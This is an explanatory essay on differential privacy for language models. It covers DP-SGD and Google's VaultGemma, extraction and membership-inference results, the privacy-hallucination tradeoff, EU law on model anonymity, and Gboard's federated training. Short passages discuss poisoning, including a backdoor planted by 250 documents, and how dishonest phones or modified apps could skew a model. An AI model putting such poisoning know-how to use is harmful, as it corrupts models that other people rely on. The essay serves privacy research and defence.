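*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) argues that hiding a model's training data from its users conflicts with the model's usefulness. It therefore recommends removing private data before training, or using it only to fine-tune models for people authorised to see it.

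Their proof concerns a classifier for cats and dogs. An attacker picks two datasets of n examples that differ in a single example, sees a model trained on one of them, and has to guess which one it was. Let a be the attacker's advantage, meaning that the best attacker guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + a. As in the earlier proof about private averages, changing the examples one at a time, here by flipping their labels, can alter the model only slightly at each step. But after all n flips, an accurate learner must call cats dogs and dogs cats. It follows that

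accuracy ≤ 1/2 + n·a

If a is negligible in the cryptographic sense, the classifier is hardly better than a coin flip.

Ordinary differential privacy doesn't require the attacker's advantage to be so small, so the theorem rules out perfect secrecy but still allows useful privacy. With 50,000 images, the bound permits 99% accuracy as long as a is at least 0.00001, meaning the attacker guesses correctly at least 50.001% of the time. Under pure differential privacy for replacing one example, that minimum corresponds to an ε of about 0.00004, which is thousands of times stricter than anyone uses in deep learning.

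The recommendation to exclude confidential data from training still has merit, because exclusion is the only protection that works against every attack from the start. Villa and colleagues concede that somebody has to identify the confidential data first, which is itself a classification problem for AI. Identifying it is hardest for the rare facts in prose that Feldman's theory suggests are worth learning.

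### When the law treats a model as anonymous

EU data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous information. In Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so regulators have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, even unintentionally. They have to consider all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

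The opinion doesn't set a numerical threshold for "insignificant". Pythia-6.9B would presumably fail, since it completes a fifth of the sampled email addresses. Differential privacy with a small ε would be strong evidence of anonymity, but the legal test doesn't require it, because the test concerns realistic attackers rather than the worst case. A developer could therefore pass by showing that good attacks fail, without proving that all attacks fail. Excluding private data doesn't make a model anonymous, because EU law also treats public information about a person, such as a politician's published birthday, as personal data.

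The definition of personal data is in dispute. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper by the legal scholar Korff on a proposed change to the definition. Korff argues that the change would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU. He welcomes the proposal's withdrawal but warns that attempts to revive it continue.

Regulators have begun to insist that companies exclude the most sensitive sources from training data. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, concerns agents that can read a user's email and direct messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data from these services, including messages from people who didn't know that an agent was reading them. The regulator told the companies that such training violates the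 GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The regulator also said that they may use special categories of data, such as health records, only in full compliance with the GDPR.

If the companies keep these commitments, the messages they leave out are safe from every extraction attack on the resulting models. But outsiders would struggle to tell from a model whether a company had broken its commitments, because even the strongest membership attacks are unreliable for most texts. To check, the regulator would need to inspect the training data or the company's records of it.

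## VaultGemma: a language model trained entirely with differential privacy

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens in its training data. According to Google's documentation page, *vaultgemma 1b*, it was the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy at the time. Google found no memorised text in its tests. But VaultGemma scores about as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and its guarantee weakens quickly for text that appears more than once.

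### How DP-SGD hides each example

Google used DP-SGD, which is short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the algorithm its standard form. With N training examples and an expected batch size of B, it works as follows:

1. Put each example into the batch with probability q = B/N, independently of the others.
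2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
3. Add up the clipped gradients. Then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide the result by B, and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.
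5. After T such steps, compute the total ε and δ from q, σ and T.

The developer adds noise at every training step, where clipping prevents any one example from changing the sum of gradients by more than C. Adding noise once, to the finished parameters, would be simpler, but it would require a useful bound on how far a single example could have moved them, which generally doesn't exist for neural networks.

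The last step is hard because thousands of small leaks have to add up to a modest total. Abadi and colleagues track the privacy loss, the logarithm of how many times more likely an outcome is with a given example than without it. Their moments accountant adds up bounds on averages of this loss that give extra weight to large values, and converts the result to ε and δ only at the end. For 10,000 steps with σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and batches of 1% of the data, it gives a total ε of 1.26. The advanced composition theorem, which ignores the type of noise, gives 9.34. The algorithm's true privacy is the same in both cases, but the tighter bound lets a developer add less noise for the same guarantee.

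### Why private training needs huge batches

The noise in the sum doesn't depend on the number of examples in the batch. After division by B, the noise has a standard deviation of σC/B in each entry, so doubling the batch halves this standard deviation. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, call σ/B the noise-batch ratio.

Training a model with d parameters adds noise to all d entries of the average gradient. The noise vector has a length of about σC√d/B, where σ is the noise multiplier, C is the clipping norm and B is the batch size. VaultGemma has σ = 0.614 and about a billion parameters. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000 sequences, the noise would be about 19 times as long as the longest average gradient that clipping allows. With VaultGemma's actual batch of about 518,000 sequences, the noise is about 0.04C long. That may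 still be longer than the average gradient, but the noise points in a new random direction at every step and mostly cancels out over a long run, whereas the useful part of the gradient adds up.

Larger batches stop helping at some point, because each example then takes part more often and needs more noise to hide it. Abadi and colleagues prove that, for large enough batches, it is sufficient to choose

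σ = c · q√(T·ln(1/δ)) / ε

where c is a constant. Since q = B/N, the noise-batch ratio is then c√(T·ln(1/δ))/(Nε), which doesn't contain B. From there on, only more data, fewer steps or a larger ε reduces the noise. McKenna and colleagues put the turning point at a batch size of roughly N√(ε/T).

### The training run

The technical report by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), *VaultGemma*, gives the settings. The training data are the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles that Google had used for Gemma 2, an ordinary model. The run took 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences, so the number of tokens processed was

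100,000 × 517,989 × 1,024 ≈ 53 trillion.

The dataset holds about 12.7 billion sequences of this length, so training used each one about four times on average. A given sequence had a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any particular batch.

The guarantee depends heavily on that small chance, because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.614C, less than the most one sequence can contribute. If an observer knew that a sequence was in a particular batch and saw the result of that step, the step alone would have an ε of about 11. The total ε stays at 2 because the observer doesn't know which batches contained the sequence.

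The sampling therefore has to be truly random, but many programs instead shuffle the data and go through them in order. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), which describes the software library behind VaultGemma, warns that this invalidates the guarantee. Such mistakes are easy to miss because a model with too little protection trains smoothly and scores better. VaultGemma used random sampling and then padded or cut each batch to a fixed size, which suits the hardware. Padding made up less than 2% of a batch.

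Two details slightly weaken the guarantee. First, δ is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is about one over the number of sequences but should be far smaller. This leaves no safety margin, although it doesn't mean that the model reveals a sequence outright, because privacy degrades gradually with Gaussian noise. Second, the tokenizer came from earlier Gemma models and has no privacy guarantee.

The run took about 3 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The same computation would train an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Clipping itself adds a smaller overhead. In tests of the JAX-Privacy library on a single graphics card, private training of transformers, the networks used for language models, ran at 62% to 75% of the ordinary speed.

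### Scores from five years earlier

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2. The guessing column shows the score expected from choosing at random among the answers offered.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 25% | 26.5% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
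| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25% | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 25% | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50% | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33% | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50% | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia, no answers offered) | about 0% | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

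Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That seems fair, though GPT-2 scores higher than VaultGemma on several tests. GPT-2's score on ARC-Challenge is suspicious, as it is higher than that of the much newer Gemma 3. VaultGemma does worst, relative to Gemma 3, on trivia, where it answers fewer than a third as many questions correctly. On questions about social situations, it is only three points behind. Many trivia answers appear in few documents, so this fits the argument that models have to memorise rare examples to be accurate.

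### What remains for a secret that appears seven times

To test for memorisation, Google took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. Google counted both exact copies and near copies, in which up to 10% of the tokens could differ. VaultGemma produced neither, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison produced some.

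However, a random sample consists mostly of text that is rare in the training data, and such text is also the best protected. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public dataset. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. Nobody outside Google can confirm that these passages were in VaultGemma's training data, but in one case the model completed half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that it could hardly have produced by chance.

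These results are consistent with the guarantee because the privacy unit is a single sequence. Google sampled its training documents from many sources, and one document could appear up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources. Each copy counts as a separate unit.

Suppose a document contains a six-digit code, and a model trained without it would output the code with a probability of one in a million. If each copy of the code lies in one sequence, then by group privacy, k copies can raise this probability to at most e^(2k) times its original value, plus a δ term that also grows with k. The limits are as follows.

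| Copies | Total ε | Total δ | Highest probability of printing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00000000011 | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0000000009 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0000004 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 | no limit |

For seven copies, the permitted factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee doesn't rule out the model printing the code every time. The guarantee is even weaker for long documents. A 5,000-token document fills about five sequences, so seven copies take up about 35 units and have a total ε of 70.

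The real risk is probably much smaller than the table suggests. The analysis of DP-SGD assumes an observer who sees the model after every step, but VaultGemma's users see only the final model. A rough estimate of their view treats all steps alike. Over 100,000 steps, the noise along any one direction adds up to about 0.614 · √100,000 ≈ 194 times C, while seven copies, used four times each, contribute at most about 29C. The noise would therefore hide the code, and matching it would take about 50 copies whose contributions all point in exactly the same direction. This agrees with both memorisation tests, since text that is common in the Pile may well appear hundreds of times on the web. However, this is only an estimate, and the proof guarantees only the limits in the table. A calculation tailored to DP-SGD could probably prove a better limit for seven copies, because two of them rarely fall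 into the same batch.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe the guarantee informally in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally provide it. They add that a guarantee for each user would be better when it is clear which data belong to whom.

For the same reason, the guarantee does little against poisoning. In ordinary models, 250 documents planted a backdoor, and the guarantee allows that many documents to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at least e⁵⁰⁰.

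### Facts that the noise wipes out

DP-SGD does not distinguish private details from useful but rare facts, so a model trained with it can fail to learn those facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that such a model makes more false statements rather than leaving out what it failed to learn.

They fine-tuned the older open model GPT-J-6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that were written after GPT-J's training data were collected. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens. The models then generated articles on the same topics, and FactScore, an automatic method, split each text into single claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims that passed.

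| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning added only four or five points, and privacy removed more than half of that gain on science and nearly all of it on AI, where many of the subjects were new to the model. The difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning on AI articles at ε = 16 isn't statistically significant. The private models often did better on perplexity, so a developer who looked only at that measure would miss this loss. Private fine-tuning didn't noticeably damage what GPT-J already knew.

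Automatic scoring is imperfect, so five computer science students also checked claims from 30 of the topics. In the better texts, they found support in the source article for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the ε = 16 model's.

Ramesh and colleagues gave VaultGemma the same writing task. The last column of the table refers to 250 older Wikipedia articles.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
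|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

On science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, although GPT-2 was trained before those articles were written. No model in the table differs from VaultGemma only in being trained without differential privacy. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data but has twice as many parameters, and Gemma 3 1B is a similar size but uses a newer training method. Both outperform VaultGemma by similar margins, however, so most of the gap is probably due to differential privacy.

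A possible explanation is that noise makes a model less certain about the next word. In the fine-tuned models, it took more tokens to cover 90% of the probability, and this number grew as ε fell. When a model hasn't learned the right name or date, the probability spreads over many wrong candidates, and the model still has to output something.

To find out how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts about fictional places. Without privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned no facts even at that rate. When training started from random parameters, a fact had to appear 30 times per pass at ε = 1,311, which is hardly a privacy guarantee, and the model learned nothing at any stricter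 setting.

These thresholds come from a small experiment with five facts at each frequency, and they don't apply directly to VaultGemma, which learned some facts at ε = 2 from a much larger dataset. The definition of differential privacy also permits much faster learning. With ε = 2 per sequence, raising the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one half takes at least seven sequences. The same calculation applies to the secret code, so an algorithm that learned facts this efficiently would also learn secrets that appear in seven sequences.

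### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved how much accuracy private training must lose in the worst case when the loss is convex. Let R be the diameter of the region of permitted parameters, and let G be the most that the loss on one example can change per unit of distance. With n examples, the average loss then exceeds the lowest possible value by at least about

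- GR · d/(εn) under pure differential privacy
- GR · √d/(εn) if a small δ is allowed

and in each case, some algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of this. The √d has the same origin as in the lower bound for private averages, namely noise in every direction.

For VaultGemma's values of d, n and ε, d/(εn) is about 0.04, while √d/(εn) is about one in 800,000. Unless GR is enormous, the bound that allows for δ is far too small to explain VaultGemma's scores. Nor does it show that better scores are possible, because the algorithm that matches it is proven to do so only for convex losses, and neural networks' losses aren't convex. That algorithm also processes n² examples, about 3 billion times as many as VaultGemma's training run did.

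Any algorithm with a small ε will fail to learn facts that appear in only one sequence, but this barely affects the average loss, because each such fact makes up a tiny part of the text. The theorems therefore don't prove that privacy makes VaultGemma's low average performance unavoidable.

### What more data and computing power would buy

McKenna and colleagues developed scaling laws to predict how good a private model can get with a given amount of data and computation. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using 18 levels of noise, and fitted the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio. Privacy accounting gives the noise-batch ratio for any ε, dataset and batch size, so the fitted function can predict a training run's loss before the run takes place. Google used a refined version to plan VaultGemma and predicted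 its final loss to within 1%.

According to the scaling laws, private models should be much smaller than ordinary ones. With 10²² operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, and VaultGemma's is about 53,000. Even when the guarantee is relaxed to ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio behaves more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio without privacy.

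Beyond some point, more computation lowers the loss only if the developer also adds data or raises ε. If 100 million people contribute one sequence each and ε is 1, the loss levels off at around 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. For a private model with a billion parameters, McKenna and colleagues suggest 10²³ operations, data from a billion people and an ε of about 10.

VaultGemma hasn't reached that limit. With 12.7 billion sequences, ε = 2 and 100,000 steps, the formula N√(ε/T) puts the turning point at a batch of about 57 million sequences, over 100 times the actual size. The formula is rough, but it suggests that Google could have reduced the noise much further with the same data and guarantee. A batch ten times as large would cut the noise by somewhat less than a factor of ten and take ten times the computation. However, the laws were fitted to the loss on missing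 words, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee fewer false statements.

Making the model larger as well would use up part of the benefit. According to Wang, Bu and Zhang's *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026), privacy noise spreads over all directions in a layer, while the gradient is concentrated in a few. If the noise dominates and the developer keeps the total size of the updates steady, making the layers four times as wide halves the useful part of each update. The paper's rules for setting the step size and clipping let a developer tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one, but the larger model still needs less noise, and therefore bigger batches or more data.

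As of December 2026, nobody seems to have released a language model larger than VaultGemma that was pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues used VaultGemma in 2026 when they needed a model pretrained this way for their comparison.

### Private fine-tuning of a public model

Most developers who want privacy take a model already trained on public data and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) collects older image-recognition results showing that this works much better than using DP-SGD for all of the training.

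| Private dataset | Pretraining without privacy | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 8 | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 1 | 96.7% |
| ImageNet | none | 8 | 39.2% |
| ImageNet | JFT-300M, a far larger image collection | 4 | 81.7% |

A pretrained model already recognises shapes and textures, so the private data only have to adjust it. (Individual records in this field deserve some caution. Bao and Bindschaedler repeated the experiments behind 11 techniques and found that only seven fully kept their advantage on other datasets or models.)

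Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters using differential privacy, according to the *JAX-Privacy* paper. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the method to a code-completion model, so that the model can learn from a company's code without exposing that code.

Like El-Mhamdi and colleagues, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini have objected to calling a model private when differential privacy covers only its fine-tuning data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues cite this objection as a reason for building VaultGemma, and add that fine-tuning doesn't erase personal details the model has already memorised from the web. People whose details are on public web pages rarely agreed to have them used for training. A developer who fine-tunes a model with the *JAX-Privacy* software usually can't protect those details, because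 someone else did the pretraining.

Overlap between the two datasets is another problem. If a supposedly private record was also in the pretraining data, the fine-tuning guarantee does little to protect it, and test results look better than they would on new data. Ramesh and colleagues chose recent Wikipedia articles for this reason. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist largely of photographs of animals and vehicles, so the table may overstate how well the method would work on other kinds of images, such as medical scans.

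Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested whether similarity alone also increases leakage. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B on data that resembled its pretraining data and on data that didn't, then ran a strong membership attack. At ε = 8, the attack's average AUC was 0.78 for similar data and 0.73 for dissimilar data, where 0.5 is guessing. Similar data leaked about as much whether or not it had been in the pretraining set.

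These averages overstate the evidence for an effect of similarity. Most of the difference comes from one fine-tuning method, and with another the order is reversed. At ε = 0.1, the attack still averaged AUCs of 0.64 and 0.61, although a valid guarantee of that strength keeps the expected AUC below about 0.55 when the training texts are chosen at random. Part of the measured leakage must therefore come from a flaw in the private training or from something other than training, such as differences between the texts inside and outside the training set.

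A developer can avoid the objection by fine-tuning VaultGemma with DP-SGD, which gives both stages a privacy guarantee. For a text that appears once in each stage, the two values of ε add up. But the resulting model would inherit VaultGemma's weak factual knowledge, so developers have a strong incentive to start from a better model whose pretraining data is unprotected. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented a workflow for companies that fine-tune Gemma models on their own data. Its stated aim is to protect the fine-tuning dataset from extraction, so people in the pretraining data have only the protection the original developer gave them.

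## Phone keyboards: privacy for each user in a deployed system

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of text, so it is weaker for anyone whose details appear in several. The language models in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, have a guarantee that covers everything a phone contributes to training. These models suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank corrections. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of them, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters each.

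### Training without collecting the text

Google trained these models with federated learning, which leaves the training text on the phones:

1. The server sends the current model to about 6,500 phones that are charging, idle and on an unmetered network.
2. Each phone trains its copy on the text stored there and sends back an update, which lists how much each parameter changed.
3. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts the next round.

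Training takes between about 400 and 3,600 rounds. The server never receives the messages, but this doesn't guarantee privacy, because the updates depend on the messages. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words with high accuracy from updates to Gboard's next-word model, and could also reconstruct the word order. Adding noise on the phone did not stop the attack.

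Hiding the updates isn't enough either, because the finished model can still memorise text. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that federated learning aims for the same accuracy as ordinary training, so a large model trained this way would memorise its data too.

### Noise that later rounds cancel

The privacy guarantee requires each phone to clip its whole update to a maximum length C and the server to add noise to the sum. But DP-SGD, the method behind VaultGemma, also relies on random batches for much of its privacy, and a server can't draw phones at random if they are available only while charging on Wi-Fi. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) proposed DP-FTRL, which doesn't need random batches. The noise it adds in different rounds partly cancels.

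This works because the model depends on the running total of all updates so far. With independent noise of size s in each round, the noise in the total grows to about 45s after 2,000 rounds. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, describe a simple alternative, in which each round subtracts a fraction λ of the previous round's fresh noise:

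noise in round t = z_t − λz_(t−1)

noise in the total = z_t + (1 − λ)(z₁ + … + z_(t−1))

With λ = 0.9, only a tenth of each old noise term remains in the total. But an observer who sees every round can use later results to work out part of the earlier noise, so if each phone takes part once, the fresh noise must be 1/√(1 − λ²), or about 2.3, times as large for the same guarantee. Even with this larger noise, the noise in the total after 2,000 rounds is only about 10.5s.

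Gboard's schemes spread the cancellation over many rounds. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that one improved scheme more than halved the privacy loss of a production model with all other settings unchanged. That scheme needed memory for hundreds of copies of the model, while the version the paper proposes needs about four.

The guarantee also depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds pass between its contributions. A timer on each phone therefore keeps it out of training for several days after it contributes. For Spanish in Spain, a one-day timer kept a phone's contributions at least 313 rounds apart. A six-day timer raised this to 526 rounds, so no phone took part more than three times. This more than halved the privacy loss, and the new model's suggestions were slightly better.

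### What ρ = 1 means

Google states the privacy cost in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which has a single parameter, ρ. It limits the privacy loss, the logarithm that the moments accountant for DP-SGD also tracks. With Gaussian noise, the loss in the worst case follows a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The ρ values of separate training runs add up. A standard formula converts ρ to ε for any chosen δ:

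ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

For ρ = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this gives an ε of 10.6. An exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives about 9.6, consistent with the 9.56 that Xu and colleagues report for ρ = 0.99.

This protection is moderate. It makes near-certainty about whether a phone took part rare, but doesn't hide participation well. An ε of 9.6 is very weak on its own, since it allows the odds that a phone took part to rise by a factor of almost 15,000, but under the bell curve so large a rise is extremely unlikely. If the phone did take part, the median factor is e, about 2.7, so an observer who started with a 1% suspicion would typically end up just below 3%. The odds rise more than a hundredfold in only about one such case in 200. An observer who starts at 50% can guess correctly at most 76% of the time.

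The last column below gives the same limit on guessing for three Gboard models.

| Model | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Best possible guess, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese in Portugal, 2023 | 1.86 | 13.69 | 83% |
| *Example from the text* | 1 | 9.6 | 76% |
| English in the US, 2023 | 0.25 | 4.49 | 64% |
| Portuguese in Brazil, 2024 | 0.014 | 0.98 | 53% |

These limits hold even for an observer who sees the model after every round. But the privacy unit is a device, so a person who contributes from two phones has twice the influence, which quadruples ρ. Each guarantee also covers only one training run, so a phone in Spain that helped train both the next-word model (ρ = 0.35) and the model that ranks corrections (ρ = 0.89) has a total ρ of 1.24. Google's figures don't count the runs it used to tune settings.

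### What users noticed

Google compared the new next-word models with their predecessors in live tests. The table shows the relative changes in how often a suggestion matched the word the user typed next and how often users picked a suggestion.

| Language and country | Phones (estimate) | ρ | Previous model | Matching suggestions | Picked suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | 3.2 million | 0.48 | word-sequence counts | +12.5% | +8.3% |
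| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.8 million | 1.86 | word-sequence counts | +7.8% | +4.0% |
| English, US | 13 million | 1.31 | neural network without DP | +0.1% | −0.4% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 0.45 | neural network without DP | +0.3% | +0.2% |
| English, India | 7.7 million | 1.14 | neural network without DP | +0.4% | +0.2% |

The large gains in the first two rows come mostly from replacing a much older technique. The last three rows are better evidence of the effect of privacy, and users would hardly have noticed those differences. These tests don't isolate how much privacy reduces quality, though, because Google had pretrained the private models on public web text, which helped them. The models that rank corrections reduced the share of words users had to change by 0.7% to 2.0%, and users typed 0.3% to 0.8% faster.

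*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that more than 30 such models were in use in over 15 countries by February 2024. Two of them had an ε just below 1. For the Brazilian one, Google used over 12,000 phones per round and let each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Such infrequent participation requires many phones. Portugal has so few that, with 6,500 per round, each would have to take part again about every 128 rounds. Speakers of widely used languages can therefore get much better privacy for the same quality of suggestions.

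Microsoft has taken a similar approach with its SwiftKey keyboard. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) explains that privacy rules had limited SwiftKey's developers to typing data from 2018 or earlier, and that differential privacy let them train on more recent text.

### How far from maximal accuracy?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues called smart keyboards perhaps the most insidious collectors of language data. They argued that if developers applied differential privacy correctly, the models would provably be far from maximal accuracy and would be too inaccurate to be useful. Gboard's results contradict this for small next-word models.

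Model size explains much of the difference. Gboard's 2023 models used noise with a standard deviation of 7C in each entry of the summed update. Averaged over 6,500 phones, the noise vector for a model with 4.4 million parameters is about 2.3C long. With a trillion parameters, it would be over 1,000C long. DP-FTRL also limits how much noise accumulates over the rounds. In the version Google used in 2023, the total after 2,000 rounds contains at most ten noise vectors, each about 2.3C long, with a combined length of about 7C. The useful parts of 2,000 updates can add up to a much longer vector.

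Next-word prediction also suits private training because millions of people type the same common phrases. The model, which chooses among 10,000 to 20,000 words, can learn these phrases without depending on any one person's data, and it loses little by missing a phrase that only one person uses. A model this small can reach only modest accuracy. In Spain and Brazil, its first guess is right about 14% of the time.

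The 2022 argument remains plausible for larger models, because Gboard shows only that privacy reduces performance little in models of this size. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also want ε to be much smaller than 1, and the lowest ε among the Gboard models is only just below 1. Protecting each phone also does not protect a secret that many people type, since ρ for ten phones together is up to 100 times that for one.

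### When the server cannot see who sent what

For two of the 2023 models, US English and Spanish in Spain, Google added secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the phones' updates to the server. In its basic form, each phone adds random numbers to its update, and these cancel out in the sum. If one phone adds 731 to its value and another subtracts 731, the server receives two meaningless values but still gets the right sum.

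This blocks attacks like Suliman and Leith's by anyone who sees only what the server sees. It also prevents the server from filtering out poisoned updates, because filters have to compare individual updates. A server that sees only the sum can't tell whether a large change came from thousands of phones or from one.

The guarantee from clipping depends on whether the attacker's phones run the genuine app. If they do, the attacker can only supply false text, and the group privacy guarantee limits the damage. For the US model, with ρ = 0.25, if a bad outcome has a 1% chance without an attack, one additional phone can raise that chance to at most 5.3%. Three phones can raise it to at most 42%, and with ten the guarantee no longer rules out anything.

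Clipping still limits larger attacks but doesn't make them harmless. If an attacker controls 0.1% of the phones in each round, they can shift the average update by at most 0.002C. Over 2,000 rounds, shifts in the same direction could add up to 4C, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only about 0.003C. The noise does little to counter such an attack because it is spread over millions of directions.

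An attacker with a modified app faces even fewer limits. The phone itself clips its updates and runs the timer, and Xu and colleagues state their guarantee only for "well-behaved clients", or phones that follow these rules. Phones that break the rules don't weaken the privacy of the others, but the paper gives no limit on what they can do to the model. With secure aggregation, the server can't check that an update is within the clipping limit. The protocol has to allow for sums as large as 6,500 phones could produce, so a single dishonest phone could influence the model as much as thousands of honest ones. Phones could attach a cryptographic proof that their hidden update obeys the limit, but this would take extra computation.

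### Sealed servers and synthetic messages

Google has since moved much of this work off the phones. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) still emphasised that raw typing data stayed on each device. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Only approved programs can decrypt the data, and they do so inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor designed so that even the server's operator can't look inside. Google publishes the approved programs, so outsiders can check that the training adds the promised noise.

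The new system also improves privacy, because the program has all the data before training starts and can space out each phone's appearances. In training one English model, no phone took part more than three times in 5,000 rounds, compared with up to eight in the old system. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model with ρ = 0.215 performed about as well as the existing one with ρ = 0.641. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this reduction in ρ lowers ε from about 7.5 to 4.1.

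The change should also help against poisoning. Clipping and scheduling now happen on the server, so a modified phone can still submit false data but can't skip those steps. A filter could also run inside the sealed environment without showing anyone's text to the operator. However, Daly and colleagues don't claim any guarantee against poisoning, and they acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security weaknesses. So far, they have trained only models with up to 10 million parameters this way.

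Google's larger keyboard models, such as the one for proofreading, learn from synthetic text instead. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a large language model to turn public web text into chat messages and to write new ones. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that pretraining on this text made next-word predictions 22.8% more accurate than pretraining on ordinary web text. The advantage was slight after private training on real typing data.

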